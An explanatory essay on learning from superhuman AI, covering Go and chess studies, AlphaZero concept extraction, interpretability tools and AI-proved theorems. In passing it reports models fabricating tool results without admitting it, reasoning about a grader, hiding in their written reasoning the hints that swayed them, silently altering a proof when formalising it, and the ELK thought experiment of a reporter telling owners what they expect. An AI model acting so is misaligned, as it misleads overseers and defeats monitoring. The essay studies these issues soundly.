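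Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and compared 58 whose first scores were neither very high nor very low. All answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions where they learned the right move, and then answered 15 more questions. During the training, 29 of them also saw explanations. The explanations made no clear difference to wins in one move, which people could find just by looking. For wins in two moves, people who saw explanations did better than those who taught themselves. For wins in three moves, the people who saw explanations did worse after training than before, and Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations were harmful.

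They propose two limits that make Michie's window more precise. An explanation harms people if it is too complex for them to learn in full, because they then apply a half-remembered rule. It helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than working out the answer directly. Consistent with this, none of the 43 people who explained their choices in writing gave a good description of the strategy for winning in three moves.

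This evidence is thin. The comparison leaves out the best and worst players, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think the adults in those trials already knew the game too well and the schoolchildren got more information than they could handle. Still, the harmful explanation was correct, so checking that an AI's explanations are true would not have caught the problem.

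Breaking the material into steps may help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to use merge sort to order objects by weight, with only a balance that compares two at a time. To merge two ordered groups, you repeatedly compare the lightest object left in each and take the lighter one. To sort a whole collection, you merge single objects into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. People who learned to merge before they tried to sort did better than people who learned in the opposite order, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem up. Those who also saw machine-made explanations adapted their strategies and performed better still.

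People had written the templates for all these explanations, but in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models do the writing. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative place to test. The best test rules out about half the possible faults, just as the best trial with the egg and the brine halved the remaining range. To see whether people could transfer the idea, the researchers also asked them to find a blockage in a system of water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

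The researchers analysed the results of 144 people. Forty taught themselves, 62 read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The three groups did about equally well on all three kinds of problem. Among the 56 people who had started well, those who read the experts' explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those who taught themselves, while the language models' explanations gave no advantage. The researchers found this pattern only by dividing up the data afterwards, so a new trial would need to confirm it.

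The language models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were far weaker than today's, and a current model might well explain the strategy better. But the researchers also had language models grade explanations. These graders scored the model-written explanations higher than the templates that had worked in the earlier trials, even though the longer, better organised text taught people nothing extra. Developers who want to know whether an explanation teaches people anything will have to test it on people.

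### Go players after AlphaGo

The laboratory trials were short and used small problems, but professional Go players have studied machines for years, and their careers depend on it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and players could soon run programs of similar strength on their own computers.

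In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's recommended move. If the estimated chance was 55% after the recommended move and 52% after the player's, for example, the player's move reduced it by 3 percentage points. They counted a move as novel if no earlier game in the records had followed the same sequence up to and including that move.

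The quality of professional Go play changed little for decades, then rose sharply after 2016. Novel moves also became more common and came to be associated with better play. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI programs encouraged players to give up traditional openings and explore.

To test whether players had only memorised what the programs did, Shin and colleagues separated moves that matched the program's choice from moves that did not. According to an essay by Henrik Karlsson, they attributed about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised and the other 60% to moves that differed from the program's.

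That is good evidence that players had learned something more general than a list of moves, but it doesn't establish how much they understood. A player might have picked up a rule of thumb from the programs, such as to invade a corner early, and applied it by habit in new positions. New openings might also lead to positions in which mistakes do less harm. And because a program supplied the scores, a player who learned to favour the moves it rates highly would score better even where its ratings were wrong. This last problem is small, since the programs rate moves well enough to beat every professional in normal play.

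Karlsson also points out that players improved mainly after Leela Zero, a free program, was released more than a year after AlphaGo's victory. AlphaGo's published games had shown people only its moves. With Leela Zero, players could try their own moves, see the program's estimate of their chances of winning drop, and play on to find out why. The program gave no explanations in words, but players could test as many moves as they liked, as Nunn did with the endgame tables.

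Sukwoong Choi and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 749,190 professional moves. Players improved most early in the game, when the consequences of a move are hardest to foresee. They made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves matched the program's more often. Younger players gained more than older ones.

Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the spread of early chess computers, which were much weaker than modern programs. They found that the computers helped players who had few people to practise with, but that practising against them did not teach those players to exploit the mistakes people typically make.

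In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, learned a new strategy from a machine. Researchers had trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often failed to respond when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large ring of its stones. Pelrine studied the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program, without a computer's help during play. The program that found the weakness was poor at ordinary Go and lost to amateurs. The strategy was easy to teach because a person can describe it in a sentence and carry it out on the board, which puts it well inside Michie's window.

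### Does the knowledge last?

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues tested what happens when people have to learn from one another and can't keep going back to a program. In their experiments, players chose a route through a network, gaining or losing points at each step. People tend to avoid a big early loss even when it leads to larger gains. For instance, they might take three steps that gain 20 points each, for a total of 60, and miss a route that loses 100 points and then gains 140 twice, for a total of 180.

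The researchers arranged players in chains so that each could watch the previous player's solution. In some chains, one player was an algorithm that lacked the human reluctance to accept an early loss. In the first study, published in 2022, the person right after the algorithm did better, but the benefit soon faded down the chain as people went back to their usual habits.

A later study by Brinkmann and others found that machine-discovered strategies can survive. People who had never seen the machine play learned its strategy from earlier players and passed it on. The researchers say that for this to happen, the strategy must be too hard for people to find by themselves, people must be able to learn it, and it must bring a clear advantage. The last condition may explain the difference between the studies, because people have little reason to keep doing something that feels wrong unless they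 can see that it helps.

### What games leave out

Haworth and Velliste describe chess as convenient for experiments because it has a few fixed rules, a finite number of positions, and a definite result in each. Go and the route-finding game share these features. A player who misunderstands a program's idea will soon lose points for it, and can try again in a few minutes. If someone misunderstands an AI's advice about a pension system, they may not find out for thirty years, and even then the result could have other causes.

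A score also makes understanding less necessary. A Go player can benefit from a move without knowing why it works, as long as it keeps winning. In all the trials of ultra-strong learning, the researchers had to know the right answers to the new cases to tell whether an explanation had helped. When an AI explains something that no person has worked out, an examiner may have to get the answers from the same AI.

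The programs in these Go studies did not explain their own ideas, and researchers have since tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, and teach them to chess grandmasters. But Michie was mainly interested in work where failing to understand a machine can be dangerous. Van Emden and Vellino retell one of his examples, from a steel mill in the 1970s. The Hoogovens company had automated a line of rollers that pressed hot slabs into thin sheets, and kept its operators on to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing, and were tempted to step in when it was working better than they could. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they also failed to step in when they should have.

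## Can a machine's own concepts be put into human terms?

A program can play chess or Go brilliantly without any language. It may sort positions by features that affect the result but that no player has noticed. Nobody can properly explain its moves until someone finds a way to point those features out.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares putting a machine's concepts into human terms with explaining the Korean word *jeong* in *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023). *Jeong* is a feeling between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows slowly. Kim would have to tell you a lot about Korean culture before you truly understood the word, but you could learn it in time, so *jeong* isn't a case of cognitive closure.

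Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. There is some overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. Kim places move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol outside the overlap. The move surprised the commentators. Players may be able to justify it afterwards in pages of analysis, but according to Kim they don't know how to generalise from it.

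### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that only AlphaZero had and teach them to chess grandmasters. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's activity. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this activity. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

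To find such directions, the researchers used AlphaZero's look-ahead search, which rates one line of play from a given position above others. They looked for weights that score the preferred line at least as high as the worse lines at each move. If v is the list of weights, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same point in a preferred and a worse line, the condition is v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

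Suppose a layer had only three numbers. In one comparison, they are 4, 6 and 1 in the preferred line and 3, 1 and 1 in the worse one. In another, they are 7, 2 and 8 in the preferred line and 6, 7 and 6 in the worse one. Only the first number is higher in the preferred line both times, so a direction that gives it a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 separates the preferred line from the worse one in both comparisons.

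The real layer had 16,384 numbers, and many directions would satisfy the conditions. The researchers chose the one whose weights have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most weights to zero, which leaves out whatever is irrelevant. The conditions as written would also accept a direction of all zeros, so a working search has to rule that out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the scores. The search is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a solution no small change can improve is the best one overall. Computers can solve such problems reliably.

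Many of the directions were useless for teaching because they fitted only one position or represented something players already knew, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

1. They tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each direction they collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the same weights separated the preferred line from a worse one. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in those positions. It trained on some of the prototypes and took a test on others. It learned faster from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
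2. They tested whether a concept was new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. In the layer they mainly used, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the activity from human games in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

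If they had started with 1,000 candidates, about 24 would have passed the first filter and 17 or 18 would have passed both.

The test for novelty is indirect, since it compares how AlphaZero's network responds to two sets of games. A concept that is rare in human games may still be familiar to some players, and one of the grandmasters solved 6 of 16 puzzles before any teaching.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

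The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks them by name. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Nobody gave them an explanation in words or told them which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

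| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. According to Kim, coaches can spend months or even years teaching players of this strength one new thing.

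In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster playing White wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six, and they rarely make such a trade without an immediate gain. Here the trade gives White a lasting advantage, though it would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

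The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson to solving two of four afterwards. On another concept, which involves valuing space above material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected the right move in a different puzzle afterwards.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence. Only four players took part, each with a different set of concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers had also trained the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to compare with training on prototypes, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Some of the players' improvement may therefore have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues admit this, though they think such experienced players already look for non-obvious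 ideas. On the other hand, the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may miss some of what they learned. Nobody measured whether the lessons changed how they played in later games.

The grandmasters learned from examples, so the experiment did not put AlphaZero's concepts into words. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop move only loosely, as using tactical weaknesses for strategic ends, and warn that this description may not capture it. They point out that describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

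### New words and talking models

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for machines' concepts. A good word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. For example, "good move" is too general to teach a chess player anything, while a word for one exact position would be too specific to use in other games.

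A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To teach it a new word, researchers add a new list and adjust only those numbers, using examples of the concept. In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Kim and colleagues created words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, and could then use the words to request those things. They also asked the model what the new words meant, and tested its definitions by substituting them for the words and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some synonyms worked on the model even though people could see no connection between them and the concept.

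So the model's definition of a word can work for the model without meaning anything to a person. The new words also stood mostly for things people already understand, and the researchers tested how well the words controlled the model. To show that a new word can extend human understanding, they would need a word for a concept people lack, and would need to test whether people who learn it can use it in new cases.

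Interacting with a machine may help people understand its concepts. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, much as Go players did with Leela Zero. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model, like a good private tutor, infers what its user already knows and uses this to help the user build an accurate picture of the model.

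The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Its proponents say it is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model may be deceptive. They also say the conversations it involves are hard to evaluate because each person's replies change the lesson.

### Translating a model's activity into text

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity without relying on its cooperation. At first they hoped to find one neuron for each concept. When that failed, they looked for combinations of neurons, known as features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed. For example, a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

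Some researchers have since become more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work important but warns against comparing this figure directly with an earlier one of 1.7%. Even if the estimate is right, a neuron's main function could be something people have no name for.

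A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, produces whole sentences. It uses two copies of a language model. The first, called the verbaliser, receives the activity at some point in the original model and describes it in words. The second, called the reconstructor, estimates the activity from that description alone. If the activity is 3, 1 and 2 and the reconstructor produces 2, 1 and 4, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 5. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this total small, so nobody has to label the activity by hand.

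*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the tool while training Claude Opus 4.8. It revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the tool can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't report when asked. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text. In another test, they gave the model office tasks that it could not complete because a tool it needed was broken, and selected cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activity contained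 phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model represented the result as fake.

But the descriptions also contain false claims. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that training does not reduce the rate of verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, the descriptions predict the model's behavior better but include more unsupported details.

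The reward helps to explain why, because a description can allow an accurate reconstruction and still be partly false. If you tell a friend at a party to look for the tall dentist in the red hat, your friend will find the right man even if he is really a plumber. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by comparing the true account of a model's activity with other accounts. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of different activity. When the alternatives were fluent accounts of the same activity with one, two or four claims changed to false ones, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

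Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Chen proposes changing the reward so that a description has to account for the whole range of activity that would fit it, not just one example. In Chen's tests, this slowed the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful. Another problem is that describing the activity at every word of a long transcript takes too much computation.

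In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a network's activity into text has proved easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method on its models. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

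Another tool in this family is the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) present an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. All these tools can only output existing words. If a model had a concept as foreign to us as *jeong* is to most English speakers, the output might be "affection", and a reader could not tell that it was only an approximation.

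### When the explanation is not the reason

An explanation can be clear, plausible and even correct without describing how the machine reached its answer. In 2025 Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

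That correctly explains why the sum is 95, but it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. The difference matters when people have to judge the adviser itself, because a bank's model could give a respectable reason for refusing a loan when it actually refused because of the applicant's postcode.

Explanations that come from outside the model can fail too. Kim describes a popular method that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018 Kim and colleagues scrambled the trained weights of a network, which made its predictions random. The highlighted images looked almost the same as before, so they can't have shown much about what the network had learned.

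Researchers can test whether something influenced an answer by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested option with the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

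Models can also withhold answers they are able to give. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the information, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found an internal feature connected with refusal that kept the model from attending to the correct answer, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. A user who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model could not give the right ones.

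The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their thinking internally, their written reasoning can leave out more of what matters.

Translating a model's activity into words may not show what would have changed its answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the mistake. They then asked another model to work out the cause from the autoencoder's description of Qwen's activity. Its accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's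 training but not after that, and none of the changes they made to the autoencoder clearly helped. They suggest that a model's activity may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect translation would leave out part of what people want to know when they ask why a model gave an answer.

### Getting a machine to report what it knows

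In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, or could find it by changing the question. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center ask what happens when people can't do either. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict in detail what will happen there, while its owners see only a camera's picture. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's predictions would depend on the theft, so in some sense it would know about the theft, but the owners would still see a diamond.

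The owners want to add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and reward it for agreeing with them. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the AI's own information about the diamond into words. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera picture would believe and gives that as its answer.

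Suppose people judge all 1,000 training cases correctly. Both reporters get every case right, so the training doesn't favour either one. They disagree only when people would be mistaken, as with the photograph, where the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is there. People can't label such a case correctly unless they know it is a trick, and if they label it wrongly, they reward the simulator and penalise the translator.

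More careful checking helps only up to a point. The owners could expose many tricks by adding more cameras, weighing the vault's pedestal and asking other AI systems for help. But a simulator would learn to predict what people believe after this checking, so it would still give the wrong answer whenever a trick got past the checks.

Another idea is to design the training to favour the translator. Simulating a person is complicated, so a preference for simple reporters might rule out the simulator. But this works only if translation is simpler. Finding the part of the AI's representation that stands for the diamond may be easy if the AI represents the vault in something like human terms, but if its concepts are very different from ours, a program that translates them could be longer and slower than one that imitates a human observer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined a series of such proposals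 and, for each one, described a situation in which it could fail.

A similar problem could affect any adviser that learns from people's ratings of its explanations. People who don't have a chess concept can reward an explanation of it for making sense to them, but they can't tell whether it is accurate. The natural language autoencoder avoids part of this problem because its main reward depends on reconstructing activity, not on human approval. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims, but it covers only claims that another model can check against the text.

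Researchers can test their methods on facts that people know but a model fails to report, as Bazzani and Mossing did with bloggers' ages. Such tests get harder to find as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 judged all three attributes much more accurately from the text than Qwen3-8B did, which leaves less hidden knowledge for a tool to find. What people most want to learn from such a model may be something nobody knows yet, in which case researchers would have no correct answers to check their methods against.

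## What happened when AI proved theorems that nobody could follow?

A computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, so people can check an answer that nobody knew before. Such a proof can settle a question without helping anyone understand it. The first famous example is the proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border never have the same colour.

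The plan of Appel and Haken's proof is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest countries. That map couldn't include a country with only three neighbours, because you could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken listed almost 2,000 arrangements of countries, showed that the map would have to contain at least one of them, and used a computer to confirm that it could contain none, so no map needs five colours.

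A reader can work through that list without learning why four colours should be enough. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on a series of interviews, reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says nobody has found a conceptually clear proof since.

The Robbins problem turned out better. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to produce all of the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules say that order and grouping don't matter when you join statements with "or". The third says that "not (not (x or y) or not (x or not y))" is the same as x. You can check the third rule in ordinary logic by trying true and false for x and y, but showing that all the other laws follow from the three rules is much harder. William McCune's program EQP found a proof in 1996, after about eight days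 of computing. The proof was short, but its formulas were long and had no visible purpose. Bernd Dahn published a version that people could read in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later redrew the formulas as nested boxes to make the steps easier to see.

AI systems proved far harder theorems in 2026, and mathematicians had to find out whether they could make these proofs understandable, as Dahn and Kauffman had done for McCune's.

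### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether the equations can break down, with a smooth flow reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that they can. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, using roughly $6–10 million of computing. They produced a 166-page manuscript.

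James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans". A reader can't tell which parts are important and which are routine, or how one idea connects with the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that mathematicians couldn't learn much from it as it stood. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. He said OpenAI's decision to rush out an answer had forced him to publish their preliminary results before he could write them up well.

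Hardly anyone thought the theorem was wrong, because OpenAI had also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. A Lean proof therefore certifies that a theorem is true but need not explain why, just as the equation 2047 = 23 × 89 shows that 2047 is not prime without explaining why.

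The certificate covers the Lean code, not the paper that comes with it. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed how far the two can differ in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, starting with a simple example. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

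They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. The paper bounds the solution of an equation in terms of a given function. To bound the solution's first m derivatives, or rates of change up to order m, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function, while the code uses m + 5. This difference may be harmless, since the function has derivatives of every order. But elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

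Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Even so, mathematicians who get stuck on a line of the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it, so the step may be false rather than just hard.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error there can't exceed about 550, and for larger numbers the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on, and mathematicians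 extend it to nearly all complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero, apart from a known series of exceptions, lies on the line where the real part of s is ½.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me". In a footnote he said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense".

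He published the proof only as Lean code. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At ten seconds a line, reading it once would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. An independent checking program called nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and another took just over three.

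Volunteers confirmed the result within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence.

1. The statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already examined its definition in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib.
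4. The steps are valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People need to check the statement as well as the steps, because Lean accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Two of the checkers come with a proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false argument.

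Someone could carry out all four checks without learning anything about why the hypothesis is true. A traditional proof convinces people only if they can follow it, so mathematicians used to become sure of a theorem and learn the reasons for it at the same time. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

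An author can also understand a proof that nobody has verified yet. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He can explain what he meant by each step, but nobody has yet confirmed that all the steps are right.

### What mathematicians wanted from a proof

Nearly all mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and many had written papers that assumed it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told *The New York Times*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the proof doesn't answer the question "why?", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari defended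 Alpöge, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the right book and that the work of reading it could now begin.

Tao had described that work in July, in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he divided problem solving into stages. The first two are finding a proof and verifying it, and AI is already good at both. People then have to explain the proof, other mathematicians have to accept it and want to use it, and eventually it reaches the textbooks, where engineers and physicists can find it. Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for reorganising, simplifying and connecting a proof after people know it is correct. For example, if the verified result were a table of the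 factors of 2^p − 1, digesting it would mean finding the remainder rule and the reason for it.

Tao expects an age of "proof abundance", in which AI systems produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*, reports Tao's rule of thumb that people should not publish a result unless they can give experts a clear talk about it, and by that rule Alpöge published too soon.

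When a person takes months to prove something, they also learn what doesn't work and why. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. It affects how the person writes, because an author who has struggled with a problem knows which steps matter and which are only technical. OpenAI has tried to supply some of this knowledge by publishing the model's narration of its own thinking with the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Such narration may help readers, but a model can be wrong about how it reached an answer, as Claude was when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

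Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes its central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 第一财经, gives more of the argument. Whoever solves a famous open problem has usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. If companies use such problems to measure their models, they may get the solutions without the ideas. The medallists also complained that companies announced results too hastily to identify what was new or credit earlier work. They also worried about students, who learn to do research by solving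 problems themselves.

The statement had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed with it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one person to absorb. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages by many authors. Nguyen doesn't see it as a fault if an AI's proof takes a "village" of mathematicians to understand. A group can do this if the proof divides into parts that make sense separately. Human authors usually arrange their work that way, but nothing requires an AI to do so if its proof only has to pass Lean's checks.

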